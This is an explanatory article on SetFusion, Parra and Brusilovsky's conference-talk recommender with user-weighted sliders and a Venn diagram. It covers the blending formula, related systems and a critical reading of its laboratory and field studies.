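# SetFusion: Denis Parra and Peter Brusilovsky's Recommender with User-Controlled Blending and a Venn Diagram

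## Why let users control how a recommender blends its sources

SetFusion is a web interface that recommends talks to people attending an academic conference. Denis Parra built it in 2013 as a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, where Peter Brusilovsky was his adviser. It combines three recommendation methods, which users weight with sliders, and a Venn diagram shows which methods recommended each talk. Parra and his colleagues tested it in one laboratory experiment and at three conferences. In two of these four studies, they compared it with an ordinary ranked list that users could not adjust.

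A recommender system helps people choose from more items than they could look through by suggesting the few that seem relevant. The first ones, built in the early 1990s, filtered e-mail (Tapestry), selected news postings (GroupLens) and suggested music (Ringo). Most recommenders use one of a few methods. Collaborative filtering finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggests what they liked. Content-based methods compare the text or attributes of new items with those of items the user already likes. A popularity method suggests the most popular items to everybody. Each method has weaknesses. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend an item that nobody has rated yet (the "cold start" problem), while content-based methods need good descriptions and tend to suggest items very similar to those the user already likes.

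A hybrid recommender combines several methods so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Denis Parra's dissertation, *User Controllability in a Hybrid Recommender System* (Parra Santander, 2013), summarises the seven ways of combining them that Robin Burke counted in a 2002 survey. A weighted hybrid multiplies each method's score for an item by a weight and adds the results. A switching hybrid picks one method to suit the situation, a cascade uses a second method to refine the output of the first, and a mixed hybrid presents the results of several methods together. When methods contribute in proportions, someone has to set those proportions.

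Usually the designer sets the weights using stored data. Given a log of past ratings, a program can search for the weights that would have predicted those ratings best. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) describes a variant from an online newspaper, in which the system began with equal weights and adjusted them as readers rated more articles, to reduce its prediction error. Either way, the reader never sees the weights. *User-controllable Personalization*, by Parra and Brusilovsky, describes fusion as happening "behind the stage", with only a ranked list visible. Hiding the weights is reasonable because a finished list spares people from having to think about where it came from.

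But weights that suit past users on average may not suit a particular person on a particular day, and a user who gets a bad list cannot tell which method caused it. Offline tuning also requires a log of past use.

An interface has controllability if users can change how the system produces or shows its recommendations, and inspectability if they can see where a recommendation came from. Suppose a conference attendee finds her list of recommended talks full of famous names. With controllability, she can turn down the method that favours much-cited authors, and the list reorders itself. With inspectability, she can tell that a talk came from that method, perhaps by a coloured mark beside it. An interface can have either without the other. Perceived control is how far users say they felt in control, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It can differ from the control they had. For example,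 someone who drags a slider and notices no change in the list had some control but may well report none.

### Why conference talks are a hard case

Parra built the interface into Conference Navigator, a website that Pittsburgh's PAWS laboratory runs for conference attendees. They use it to read the programme and abstracts and to bookmark talks, which adds them to a personal schedule. By the time of Parra's dissertation, the site had served more than 24 conferences since 2008. The share of attendees who bookmarked talks rose from 14% (24 of 171) at the 2009 UMAP conference, on user modelling and personalisation, to 39% (69 of 176) at the 2011 one. The site already recommended talks, but Parra concedes that users gave this feature little attention compared with the schedule and the list of popular talks. He hoped that a more interesting interface would attract them.

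A system that recommends conference talks has little time to collect feedback. The programme comes out a few months before the event at best, and often only a few weeks before. Hardly anyone has read the papers by then, and few people bookmark or rate talks before the conference starts. Once a talk is over, recommending it is useless. Film recommenders can collect feedback for longer, and music recommenders get it all day as people play, skip and repeat songs that last about four minutes. Collaborative filtering suffers most from the shortage of feedback, so Parra dropped it from his plans.

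The same shortage hampers offline tuning, because a new conference has no log to tune on. Yet a talk can be relevant for several unrelated reasons. Its abstract may resemble papers the attendee has bookmarked, its authors may be widely cited, or many attendees may be planning to go. These sources produce different lists, and the attendee knows better than the system which should count for more, because that depends on whether she wants to follow her own subject or hear the talks everyone will be discussing.

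### Steering the blend and seeing it

The idea of letting users set the proportions is older than SetFusion. In *The Effect of Different Set-based Visualizations on User Exploration of Recommendations*, Verbert, Parra and Brusilovsky trace it to the "meta-recommenders" of Schafer, Konstan and Riedl in 2002, whose users rated from 1 to 5 how much a film's genre or length mattered to them. SetFusion's sliders come more directly from TasteWeights, a music recommender that Bostandjiev and colleagues built at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It starts from the artists a person has "liked" on Facebook and looks for more in three sources: related Wikipedia articles, Facebook friends with similar taste, and Twitter users reputed to be experts on those artists. Users can adjust sliders for each source and the items within it, and the recommendations change as they drag.

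The best of their automatic blends, the cross-source hybrid, favours artists on which sources agree:

score of an artist = (sum, over the sources, of source weight × that source's score for the artist) × number of sources that proposed the artist

With all source weights at 1, an artist who scores 0.5 from Wikipedia and 0.4 from Facebook gets (0.5 + 0.4) × 2 = 1.8 and ranks above an artist who scores 1.0 from Wikipedia alone.

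Thirty-two paid participants, mostly students, rated the top 15 artists from each of nine lists. Three lists came from single sources, three from automatic hybrids, and three from versions in which the participant had adjusted some or all of the sliders. A list's "utility" counted the stars an artist received above two, with a discount for artists further down. Single sources averaged between 3.52 (Twitter) and 4.42 (Wikipedia), the cross-source hybrid about 6.0, and the full interactive version 7.54, a significant gain over the cross-source hybrid (p = 0.027). (With the settings given in the paper, the printed formula cannot exceed 4, so the discount behind these scores was presumably milder than the printed one.)

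Bostandjiev and colleagues themselves call that last contrast "not a fair comparison". Users of the full version saw the list change as they moved the sliders, so they could keep adjusting until it contained artists that looked appealing. People can evidently steer towards a list they will rate highly, but it is much less clear whether steering helps them find better music than a good automatic blend would.

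TasteWeights also let users both control their recommendations and see how they were produced, which leaves unclear which one helped. Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) studied the two separately in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*. They recruited 267 Facebook users online and gave them a modified TasteWeights that drew only on friends' tastes. In the first stage, each participant adjusted the weights of artists they liked, adjusted the weights of friends, or skipped the stage. In the second, each participant saw either a bare list of ten recommendations or a graph linking liked artists, friends and recommendations.

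People who had adjusted something found the system easier to understand, and so did people who saw the graph. Those who understood the system better tended to feel more in control, and those who felt more in control tended to rate the recommendations more highly. Perceived control and a higher opinion of the recommendations were both associated with greater satisfaction. The graph's effect is more surprising because it raised perceived control without letting anyone change the list. Designers may therefore be able to make users feel somewhat more in control by showing them how the system works.

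Control changed ratings only slightly. On a five-star scale, recommendations averaged 3.27 with no control, 3.38 after people adjusted friends and 3.15 after they adjusted artists. The chain of effects is also somewhat uncertain. Knijnenburg and colleagues assigned people to the controls and the graph, but they measured understanding, perceived control, quality and satisfaction in a single questionnaire at the end, so the order of those four comes from the statistical model.

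### Talks that several sources agree on

Parra's idea for showing the blend came from TalkExplorer, an earlier tool in Conference Navigator. Verbert, Parra and colleagues presented it in March 2013 in *Visualizing Recommendations to Support Exploration, Transparency and Controllability*. TalkExplorer treats other attendees, tags and two recommendation algorithms alike, as collections of talks. The user picks some collections, and a "cluster map" draws each one as a labelled point joined to bubbles full of talks. Talks that two collections share appear in a separate bubble joined to both.

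Twenty-one attendees tried it in 2012, 14 at the Hypertext conference and 7 at UMAP. Their three tasks were to find a new talk worth attending through other people's bookmarks, then through the algorithms, then through tags. Verbert and colleagues used two measures:

- Effectiveness is the number of times people opened a set of talks and bookmarked something from it, divided by the number of times they opened such a set.
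- Yield is the number of talks they bookmarked, divided by the number of talks in the sets where they bookmarked something.

The first task, with other people's bookmarks, gave these counts:

| Set of talks | Times opened | Times it led to a bookmark | Effectiveness | Talks chosen, out of talks in the successful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's bookmarks | 75 | 23 | 31% | 23 of 276 |
| Overlap of two people | 15 | 4 | 27% | 4 of 6 |
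| Overlap of three | 12 | 5 | 42% | 5 of 14 |
| Overlap of four | 6 | 3 | 50% | 3 of 7 |

Across all three tasks, effectiveness rose from 22% for a single collection to 57% for an overlap of four, and yield rose from 9% to 50%. The difference between one collection and several was significant on both measures.

Effectiveness deserves more weight than yield here, because yield leaves out every set in which people found nothing and favours small sets, such as overlaps. The 23 successful single-person sets held 12 talks each on average, while the four successful two-person overlaps held one and a half. Someone who picks one talk from each set will therefore have a yield of 8% for single-person sets and 66% for overlaps without being any better at choosing. Adding another collection significantly improved effectiveness for tags, which on their own led to a bookmark only 6% of the time, but not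 for people or algorithms. The participants also knew a good deal about recommenders and visualisation, and they were following instructions to explore.

In a second study, 18 attendees of two conferences on learning technology used TalkExplorer without instructions and mostly stayed out of the overlaps. They kept 84% of their explorations within a single collection, compared with 68% in the first study. They opened overlaps of three collections only eight times and never opened overlaps of four. Exploring overlaps was still more effective, with effectiveness at 50% for three collections and 13% for one. Verbert and colleagues concluded that the cluster map was too complex for a non-technical audience.

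Parra had already suspected this in his dissertation, and had replaced the map with a Venn diagram, which most people know from school. At UMAP 2013, 48% of explorations in SetFusion were of overlaps, although this comparison involves different collections and audiences. A Venn diagram also typically works for no more than three sets.

### Who gains from control

Sliders also give users more work. Parra Santander notes that people who could have chosen from a ready-made list must first operate an interface, and some will like the result less. In the earlier study closest to SetFusion's setting, Jameson and a colleague examined how much control people wanted over updating their recommendations for a 2001 conference. Parra and Brusilovsky report that the study found no clear preference, and that the preference seemed to vary with the person and the situation.

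Other studies suggest which users are more satisfied when they have more control. In 2011 Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen compared five ways of interacting with a system that recommends energy-saving measures. People who knew the subject were happier with more control, while novices were happier with less. Hijikata, Kai and Nishida (2012) gave 84 people several ways to intervene in a music recommender. Only those with a strong interest in music were consistently more satisfied with more control, and this held even when the recommendations became less accurate, though Parra Santander regards the statistics as preliminary. In the same experiment, satisfaction fell when people gave feedback and the system did not use it to update the list.

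Among the 267 TasteWeights participants, those who knew a lot about music felt less in control than the others but had a higher opinion of the recommendations. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that a whole band is too coarse a unit for experts, who may love one of its albums and hate another.

Conference attendees are mostly specialists with a strong interest in the subject, so they are among the people most likely to welcome sliders. A good result with them would be a weak reason to give casual shoppers the same sliders. Parra measured such differences between users in his laboratory experiment. He also measured trusting propensity, a person's general readiness to trust others, which had been associated with higher satisfaction in the TasteWeights experiment.

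### The studies in order

Parra ran all four SetFusion studies within about five months, and he revised the interface after the first.

- **February to March 2013:** a field trial at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, in San Antonio. Attendees got either SetFusion or the static list.
- **April to June 2013:** the laboratory experiment in Pittsburgh, in which each participant used both interfaces.
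- **May and June 2013:** field trials of the revised interface at the Hypertext and UMAP conferences, with no static list for comparison.
- **July 2013:** Parra defended the dissertation, before a committee that included Brusilovsky and Paul Resnick, one of the makers of GroupLens.
- **2014:** Parra, Brusilovsky and Trattner (2014), in *See what you want to see*, reported the UMAP trial at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI).
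- **2015:** Parra and Brusilovsky published the laboratory experiment in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Parra had by then joined the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile.

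## How SetFusion computes and displays the blend

Each source in SetFusion ranks the talks it recommends, and a formula then merges the three rankings using weights that users set with sliders. The static list in the laboratory experiment used the same sources and formula, but Parra had fixed the weights in advance. The two interfaces therefore differed in what users could see and change.

### The three sources

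Bookmark popularity ranks talks by how many Conference Navigator users have bookmarked them. This source had more data in the laboratory than at a live conference because laboratory participants chose among talks from past conferences, whose bookmark counts were complete.

Text similarity starts from the titles and abstracts of papers the user has bookmarked. The program drops very common words and all words of fewer than four letters, and cuts the rest to their stems, so that "recommends" and "recommending" count as one term. It then weights each term by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times a term occurs by a factor that grows as the term gets rarer in the collection. At a conference on recommenders, "recommend" would count for little and "Venn" for a lot. The result is a vector with one number per term. Lucene, an open-source search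 library, compares it with the vector of each talk by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. (The four-letter rule is a bit crude for computing, where it throws away "web" and "HCI".)

The third source, author citations, is a guess at a talk's likely impact. Parra matched the authors' names against a copy of the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing papers, and gave each talk the citation count of its most-cited author. A student's first paper with a famous supervisor therefore scores as high as the supervisor's own papers, but a talk doesn't score higher simply because it has many authors.

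Only text similarity is personalised. Two attendees with nothing in common get identical rankings from the other two sources.

At CSCW, SetFusion used a second personalised source, which bookmark popularity replaced in the other studies. Users picked favourite authors, and the system looked for talks at the current conference by those authors' co-authors, favouring talks with several such co-authors and co-authors with many citations. Parra explains that this suited CSCW because the conference had a 25-year history, so attendees were likely to recognise the authors listed, and those authors' collaborators were likely to be presenting. The laboratory experiment used the iConference, where the method would have found few talks because the meeting was more diverse and the ACM database covered only two years of it. Parra therefore used bookmark popularity instead, and kept it for the later trials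 at Hypertext and UMAP. The CSCW results thus concern a somewhat different recommender from the other three studies.

### From three rankings to one score

The formula adapts the cross-source hybrid from TasteWeights, with ranks in place of scores:

score of a talk = (sum, over the sources that recommended it, of source weight ÷ the talk's rank in that source) × number of sources that recommended it

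Parra and Brusilovsky used ranks because the raw scores were not comparable. One source scored talks from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 10, and rescaling did not help much because the scores were also spread differently within each range. If the program had added the raw scores, the source with the largest numbers would have dominated regardless of the slider settings. Ranks are comparable across sources, but they discard the margins between scores. The second-ranked talk in a source contributes half as much as the first, however close their scores were.

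For the static list, Parra and Brusilovsky set the weights at 0.4 for popularity, 0.6 for text and 0.4 for authors. They chose these values after ten-fold cross-validation on data from the CSCW trial, in which they repeatedly fitted the weights to nine tenths of the data and checked them on the remaining tenth. The table applies these weights to three invented talks, then shows the effect of moving the text slider to 1 and the other two to 0.

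| Talk | Rank in popularity | Rank in text | Rank in authors | Score with static weights | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | not recommended | 1 | not recommended | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| R | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1.14 | 1.5 |

P is the best match for the user's bookmarks, but only the text source recommends it, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1 × 1 = 0.6. Q does fairly well in all three sources and scores (0.1 + 0.12 + 0.1) × 3 = 0.96, so it ranks above P. A user who cares only about her own subject can reverse that order by setting the text slider to 1 and the others to 0. Q then scores 1 ÷ 5 × 3 = 0.6, and P scores 1 ÷ 1 × 1 = 1.

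R stays on top even with the other two sliders at 0, when a user would expect the list to follow the text ranking, which puts P first and R second. The multiplier, as the formula is written, counts every source that recommended a talk, including sources with no weight, so R scores 1 ÷ 2 × 3 = 1.5. Popularity and citations therefore still affect the order after the user has switched them off. Anyone reusing the formula could count only sources with a weight above zero, but the order would then jump when a slider moved from 0 to 0.01. Dropping the multiplier would avoid both problems, and a talk that several sources recommend would still collect several terms in the sum.

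The multiplier also strongly favors talks that several sources recommend. With equal weights, a talk that holds the same rank in all three sources scores higher than a talk ranked first by only one source, if that shared rank is eighth or better. Whether this is wise depends on how often talks recommended by several sources are good, which the laboratory experiment could partly check.

Only the proportions between the weights affect the order, so setting all three sliders to 0.5 gives the same list as setting them all to 1. This matters for perceived control because a user who thinks all three sources sound useful and raises every slider from 0.5 to 1 will see no change.

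### Sliders, colour bars and the Venn diagram

Each source has a slider from 0 to 1 in its own colour. Users can also type a weight into a box beside it or hover over a question mark to read how the source works. The list changes only when they press a button marked "Update Recommendation List", whereas TasteWeights reordered its list as people dragged the sliders. SetFusion users can therefore set all three weights before the list changes, but they don't get the immediate feedback that would help them learn what a slider does.

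The list shows the top 30 talks, with a button for ten more. Each entry gives the title and authors, a link that opens the abstract and an icon for bookmarking. A bar at the left edge of each entry shows the colours of the sources that recommended the talk, and hovering over the bar brings up an explanation. The static list had the same entries without the bars.

In the Venn diagram, each source is an ellipse in the colour of its slider and each talk is a small circle. The three ellipses overlap to form seven areas, one for each source alone, one for each pair and one for all three. Hovering over a circle shows the talk's title, and clicking it scrolls the list to that talk. Clicking an area filters the list to the talks inside it. At CSCW, the filter left gaps where the hidden talks had been, and users had to scroll past them. Parra removed the gaps in the revised version.

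The diagram shows which talks each source returned and how far the sources agree, whereas a slider shows only how much a source counts. A user can pick out, for example, the talks that match her bookmarks and are popular but have no highly cited author, a group that no setting of the sliders can isolate. Circles with a black border are talks currently in the list, and plain circles are further recommendations that ranked too low to appear. Parra Santander calls this combination of overview and detail "depths of field", a term from marketing research, and argues that TasteWeights did not offer it.

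In other respects the controls overlap. Setting one slider to 1 and the others to 0 has the same effect as clicking on that source's ellipse, except that the remaining talks move to the bottom of the list instead of disappearing. The colour bars also show for each talk what the diagram shows for all of them. One laboratory participant called the diagram redundant for this reason, and found the sliders and colours sufficient. Parra and Brusilovsky defend having both tools because people can use whichever they find more familiar. That is reasonable, but users have to learn both tools before they can tell that one is enough for them.

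The sliders and the diagram could also interfere with each other. Another participant filtered the list by clicking on the diagram, then reset the sliders and pressed the update button, and was confused to find the filter still on. Parra and Brusilovsky had intended the filter to stay on, and concede that the interface should have made this clearer. Keeping the filter lets people reorder a group of talks without losing the group. But someone who has just asked for a new list will probably expect the whole list. A line above the list naming the active filter, with a button to clear it, might have prevented the confusion.

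### More than three sources

The formula can combine any number of sources, but the diagram limits SetFusion to three because the number of areas roughly doubles with each new source, from 7 for three to 15 for four and 63 for six. Parra and Brusilovsky chose three because TalkExplorer's users had struggled with more than three collections at once. They proposed trying other layouts for more sources.

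Parra and Brusilovsky later worked on an alternative to the Venn diagram with a group at the university in Leuven. *IntersectionExplorer, a Multi-Perspective Approach for Exploring Recommendations*, by Cardoso, Sedrakyan and colleagues, replaces the diagram with a matrix called UpSet. Each collection of talks has a column, and each combination of collections has a row. Filled circles in a row mark the collections that share its talks, and a bar shows the number of talks. Clicking on a row lists them. Each additional collection adds a column and some rows, which users read in the same way as the others.

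IntersectionExplorer uses the same kinds of collections as TalkExplorer (algorithms, attendees' bookmarks and tags), but with five algorithms instead of two. It extends SetFusion's diagram to show where many sources agree. It has no sliders for weighting the sources, so users choose a combination of them instead.

Cardoso and colleagues tested IntersectionExplorer at three conferences, asking everyone to bookmark five relevant papers. In the first study, 20 people from a 2015 conference on learning technology used both IntersectionExplorer and Conference Navigator's ordinary ranked list. They rated IntersectionExplorer significantly higher on the quality of the papers, effectiveness, trust, satisfaction and willingness to use it. Their first bookmark took longer with IntersectionExplorer than with the list and later ones took about as long, but the differences in time and clicks were not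 significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two studies had no ranked list for comparison. They involved 36 people at a digital humanities conference in 2016 and 42 at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 2017.

The matrix did get people to combine more collections. TalkExplorer's users never combined more than three without instructions, while these participants opened combinations of up to five or six. But how often people combined collections depended heavily on the audience. Single collections made up 66% of what the humanities scholars opened, against 27% and 35% at the two technical conferences. Even in the first, fairly technical group, three of the 20 participants thought the empty circles meant a match. Cardoso and colleagues add that the matrix also gets crowded when someone selects many collections.

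It is harder to say whether combinations helped people find good papers. Cardoso and colleagues measured precision, the share of papers in a combination's list that participants bookmarked. The table gives precision and, in brackets, the average number of bookmarks each time someone opened such a combination, calculated from their counts.

| What participants opened | 2015, learning technology | 2016, digital humanities | 2017, user interfaces |
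|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 5% (0.2) | 21% (1.3) | 6% (0.6) |
| Several algorithms | 9% (0.4) | 14% (0.3) | 5% (0.4) |
| Algorithms combined with people or tags | 16% (0.3) | 24% (0.4) | 11% (0.4) |
| Tags only | 39% (0.6) | 47% (0.6) | 37% (0.6) |

Cardoso and colleagues emphasise that algorithms combined with people or tags had higher precision than algorithms alone in all three studies. The difference was significant only in 2017, and precision favours small sets for the same reason that yield did with TalkExplorer. In 2017, a single algorithm listed about ten papers each time and a mixed combination about three. In both of the larger studies, users made fewer bookmarks per opening with mixed combinations than with single algorithms. Tags alone had the highest precision in all three studies, perhaps because people open tags for topics they already care about.

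The comparison between one algorithm and several is the most relevant to SetFusion, because its multiplier is based on the assumption that agreement between algorithms is a good sign. These figures give that assumption little support. Precision was higher for several algorithms than for one in 2015 but slightly lower in 2017, and in 2016 people opened combinations of algorithms only four times. However, this is not a fair test of SetFusion. Three of IntersectionExplorer's five algorithms use the words of papers the user has bookmarked, so their agreement largely reflects the same evidence. SetFusion's sources draw on text, other people's plans and citations, so agreement among them should be a better sign.

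Anyone who adds sources to SetFusion would need to change the formula as well as the diagram. With six equally weighted sources, a talk ranked 35th in all of them would score higher than a talk ranked first in only one.

### Steering by topic and in plain language

Large social platforms now also let people adjust their recommendations by topic. TikTok has sliders for about a dozen subjects, such as food and pets. They make a subject more or less frequent but never remove it entirely, according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed*. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) describes another slider for the amount of AI-generated video. Instagram shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. According to Instagram's *Introducing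 a new way to see and control your algorithm*, these requests have applied across Feed, Reels and Explore since June 2026. SetFusion's controls instead adjust the grounds for recommending an item, so users have no slider for seeing fewer talks on one subject.

Plain-language requests can cover both. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people type requests, for example for respectful posts that disagree with their views. During training, a language model judges whether a user who made a given request would approve of a given item, and smaller models learn to approximate those judgements. The recommender then adds their prediction to its weighted sum of other signals, much as SetFusion would add a fourth source. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, CTRL-Rec significantly increased their sense of control and their satisfaction. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework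 for testing recommenders that people steer through written profiles, proposes that users should ideally understand how best to make changes, be able to make the changes they want, and need little effort to do so. A text box allows a wide range of requests, but it does less to help users understand how to make changes, because an empty box doesn't show what the system can act on, while three labelled sliders show all the options at once.

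## What the laboratory experiment found

Participants in the laboratory experiment strongly preferred SetFusion to the static list and said they understood its recommendations better. It is much less clear whether SetFusion led them to better talks. The experiment is still the strongest test of SetFusion, because each participant used both interfaces, which drew on the same three sources.

Forty-two people took part. Parra excluded one who left early because no paper interested him, and another who rushed through the study in 45 minutes, half the average time. Of the remaining 40, 36 were doctoral students, mostly in information science, library science and computer science. Parra recruited them at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University and paid them $12 an hour.

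The talks came from the 2011, 2012 and 2013 iConferences, a broad meeting on information science. Each participant first went through about 50 papers from one year and bookmarked the relevant ones, which gave the text source data for its recommendations. Participants then imagined that an adviser had asked them, a week before the conference, to pick talks for themselves and their colleagues. They used one interface to bookmark at least 15 talks from a second year, filled in a questionnaire, and did the same for the third year with the other interface. Half began with SetFusion and half with the static list. At the end they rated the relevance of the talks they had seen from 1 to 5 and compared the two interfaces.

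### Preference and understanding

| Measure | Static list | SetFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmarks in total | 638 | 625 |
| Average relevance rating of talks (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Average rating of the interface (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 4.43 |
| Participants who preferred it | 0 | 36 |
| Participants who found it took more effort | 24 | 7 |

The other four participants liked both interfaces equally. On effort, five saw no difference and four could not tell.

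The similar number of bookmarks means little, because the instructions asked for at least 15 and people stopped at about 16 with either interface. The relevance ratings are low for talks that people had picked themselves, so they may include talks that participants saw but did not pick, or talks they picked for colleagues. If the ratings cover every talk on screen, they mostly reflect how relevant the conference programme was to participants, and would barely change if an interface helped people choose.

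Nobody preferred the list, and politeness is unlikely to explain that. Some participants may have been polite, since they could easily tell which interface was new, most came from Parra's own university, and one was an intern in the laboratory that runs Conference Navigator. More people also found that the list took more effort, although they spent less time on it.

SetFusion raised agreement with "I understood why the talks were recommended to me" by 1.1 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001). Parra Santander expected this, since only SetFusion explained its recommendations. The questionnaires may have added to the difference. SetFusion's questionnaire opened with an explanation that the talks came from three methods, which people could weight with sliders and examine in the diagram. The questionnaire for the static list, as printed in the dissertation, had no such introduction. The ratings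 also measure only how well people felt they understood, since nobody tested whether they could correctly say why a talk was on the list.

Ten participants praised the diagram's overlaps in their comments. One found most of the papers she wanted in the same few areas, while with the static list she felt she practically had to read every abstract. Another said SetFusion made the search "not so boring". A third, who had the sliders, the diagram and two sets of interests to think about, got tired and kept to the sliders.

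The most important criticism came from three people, who said that with at most 60 talks to look through, scanning the list was easier than learning the tools. People need little help from a recommender to pick 15 talks out of 60, so the experiment may understate how useful the controls would be with thousands of items, but it cannot show that they would help there.

### Did people find better talks?

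The main evidence that they did is mean average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranked list the relevant items are. For one list:

average precision = (sum, over each position that holds a relevant talk, of the share of talks down to that position that are relevant) ÷ number of relevant talks

If a list has two relevant talks, in positions 1 and 3, the shares of relevant talks down to those positions are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average, the average precision, is 0.83. If the relevant talks are in positions 4 and 5, the shares are 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision is 0.33. Mean average precision, the mean of these values over many lists, was 0.08 higher with SetFusion (p = 0.016). The other ranking measures showed no reliable difference between the interfaces.

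The static list gave each person one ranking to score. SetFusion produced a new one whenever someone updated the weights or filtered by the diagram, and the measure had to cover all of them. Parra Santander says it is unclear whether this makes a fair comparison. Filtering in particular moves talks up by hiding the ones above them. The average position of a talk at the moment someone bookmarked it shows how much this matters:

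| List on screen | Average position of bookmarked talks |
|---|---|
| Static list | 21.4 |
| SetFusion, starting weights | 17.2 |
| SetFusion, after changing the sliders | 19.8 |
| SetFusion, filtered by the diagram | 5.8 |

After people moved the sliders, the talks they chose were no nearer the top of the list than before. The sliders may still have helped, because someone who had already taken the best talks from the starting list had to look further down for more. The starting list had the same weights as the static list, yet the average positions of chosen talks differed by four places, so these positions depend on when people made their choices as well as on how good the ranking was. More tellingly, people who used the sliders or the diagram more did not get significantly better results on any ranking measure.

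Parra and Brusilovsky also conclude from people's bookmarks that the tools helped them find relevant papers. Of the 616 talks bookmarked in SetFusion, 360 (58%) were bookmarked after using the sliders, 173 (28%) after filtering with the diagram, and only 83 (13%) after doing neither. But they credited each bookmark to whichever setting was active at the time. If someone moved a slider once, updated the list and then bookmarked 15 talks from it, all 15 would be credited to the sliders. The 13% are therefore mostly bookmarks from the unaltered starting list, and the other 87% include an unknown number that people would have made anyway.

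Of the 40 participants, 33 updated the list with the sliders at least once, and 32 used the diagram. Many wanted one source at a time. The starting weights produced the most bookmarks, and a filter on the text source's ellipse came second, with 55. Setting the text slider to 1 and the others to 0 was also among the most productive settings.

SetFusion's scoring formula treats agreement between sources as a good sign, and the ratings are a better test of that assumption. Users of the static list could not see which sources had recommended a talk, so agreement cannot have influenced their ratings directly.

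| Recommended by | Average rating, static list | Average rating, SetFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmark popularity | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Text similarity | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Author citations | 2.29 | 2.17 |
| All three sources | 2.96 | 3.28 |

Talks recommended by all three sources had the highest average rating under both interfaces, which supports giving them some bonus. The support is weaker in comparison with text similarity, because the difference was not significant under either interface (p = 0.331 and 0.054). These ratings do not justify a formula that can rank a middling talk from three sources above the best match for the user's own interests.

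Parra and Brusilovsky go on to argue that seeing the overlap made people value these talks more. With SetFusion, the overlap scored significantly higher than both popularity and citations, whereas with the static list it scored significantly higher only than citations. But that is an indirect comparison. When Parra Santander compared the two overlap averages directly, 3.28 and 2.96, the difference was not significant. (The dissertation prints the p-value as 2.93, which is impossible.)

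### The order effect

People spent 14.9 minutes on SetFusion whether they used it first or second. They spent 12.8 minutes on the static list when it came first, but only 7.7 when it came second. Five of the ten questions that both questionnaires shared show a similar pattern. For each, Parra and Brusilovsky report how agreement with the statement changed when the static list came second, and how much that change differed for SetFusion. The last column shows the sum of the two, which is the change for SetFusion.

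| Statement | Change for the list when second | Difference for SetFusion | Change for SetFusion when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| I became familiar with the interface quickly | −0.53 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Overall, I am satisfied | −0.97 | +1.09 | +0.12 |
| I am more confident I didn't miss relevant talks | −0.92 | +1.19 | +0.27 |
| I would use it again | −0.98 | +1.10 | +0.12 |
| I would suggest it to colleagues | −1.22 | +1.54 | +0.32 |

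Parra and Brusilovsky treat the middle column as a gain for SetFusion. In their view, the simpler list served as "training wheels", letting people learn the task and the website before they had to deal with sliders and a diagram. The last column gives this only limited support, since satisfaction with SetFusion rose by just 0.12 when it came second. The larger change was in satisfaction with the list, which fell by 0.97 when people had already used SetFusion.

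The same mistake affects the time figures. The article says that people spent 82% more time on SetFusion when it came second, but that factor of 1.82 has to be multiplied by the general factor of 0.58 for coming second. The result is 1.06, or 6% more. (The article's discussion also gives 82% as the increase in slider use when SetFusion came second. Its tables give that number for people who had used Conference Navigator before.)

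Training may still have helped a little, since the gain in familiarity, 0.44, is nearly as large as the list's loss. People also felt more in control of the sliders when they used SetFusion second, by 0.79 points (p = 0.014), but having just used a list without controls could also explain this.

Both readings are also uncertain because the 20 people who used the list second are the same 20 who used SetFusion first. If they happened to be quicker and harsher than the other 20, the results would look the same, because the middle column is in effect the difference between the two groups' combined scores. Balancing the order leaves any such difference to chance, but with groups of 20 it could still be sizeable.

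Comparing only the first interface each person used avoids the order effect. In that comparison, SetFusion did significantly better on just one of the ten shared questions, the one about understanding. With groups of 20, a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance, so this doesn't show that newcomers were equally satisfied with both. But the strong preference for SetFusion came from people who had seen both interfaces, and visitors to a real website usually see only one.

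### Trust, perceived control and differences between users

The experiment cannot show whether SetFusion increased trust or perceived control, because the questions about them appeared only in the SetFusion questionnaire. Average agreement was high, at 4.03 out of 5 for feeling in control of combining the methods with the sliders, 3.95 for the statement that being able to control the methods increased trust in the list, and 3.83 for a similar statement about the diagram. For the last two, participants had to judge how a feature affected their trust, which is much harder than reporting how much they trust a list. Having participants rate "I trust these recommendations" after using each interface would have allowed a comparison.

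Several personal characteristics went with different answers or behaviour:

- Trusting propensity: people who were readier to trust others found the diagram more useful and were more likely to say it increased their trust in the recommendations. Scores ran from −8.97 to 2.98 around an average of zero, so one or two very distrustful people could account for much of this.
- Trust in recommenders: people who scored higher made more use of the sliders, by 44% for each standard deviation. The measure was a single question about whether they had occasionally followed a recommender's advice, which is closer to past behaviour than to trust.
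- Native language: the ten native English speakers used the sliders and the diagram about half as much as the others, and reported better understanding of why talks were recommended. Parra and Brusilovsky suggest that they could scan the titles and authors in the list quickly and needed less help.
- Gender: women agreed more than men that the diagram helped them understand the recommendations, by 0.74 points. Most of those who said they preferred the sliders to the diagram were men.
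- Research experience: people with more experience found the recommendations more diverse, but were less likely to lose track of time while using the interfaces.

Parra and Brusilovsky also found that people who used the diagram more thought it more useful, while people who used the sliders more thought the diagram less useful. They take this as a sign that the two tools compete for attention. It could equally mean that people who disliked the diagram turned to the sliders.

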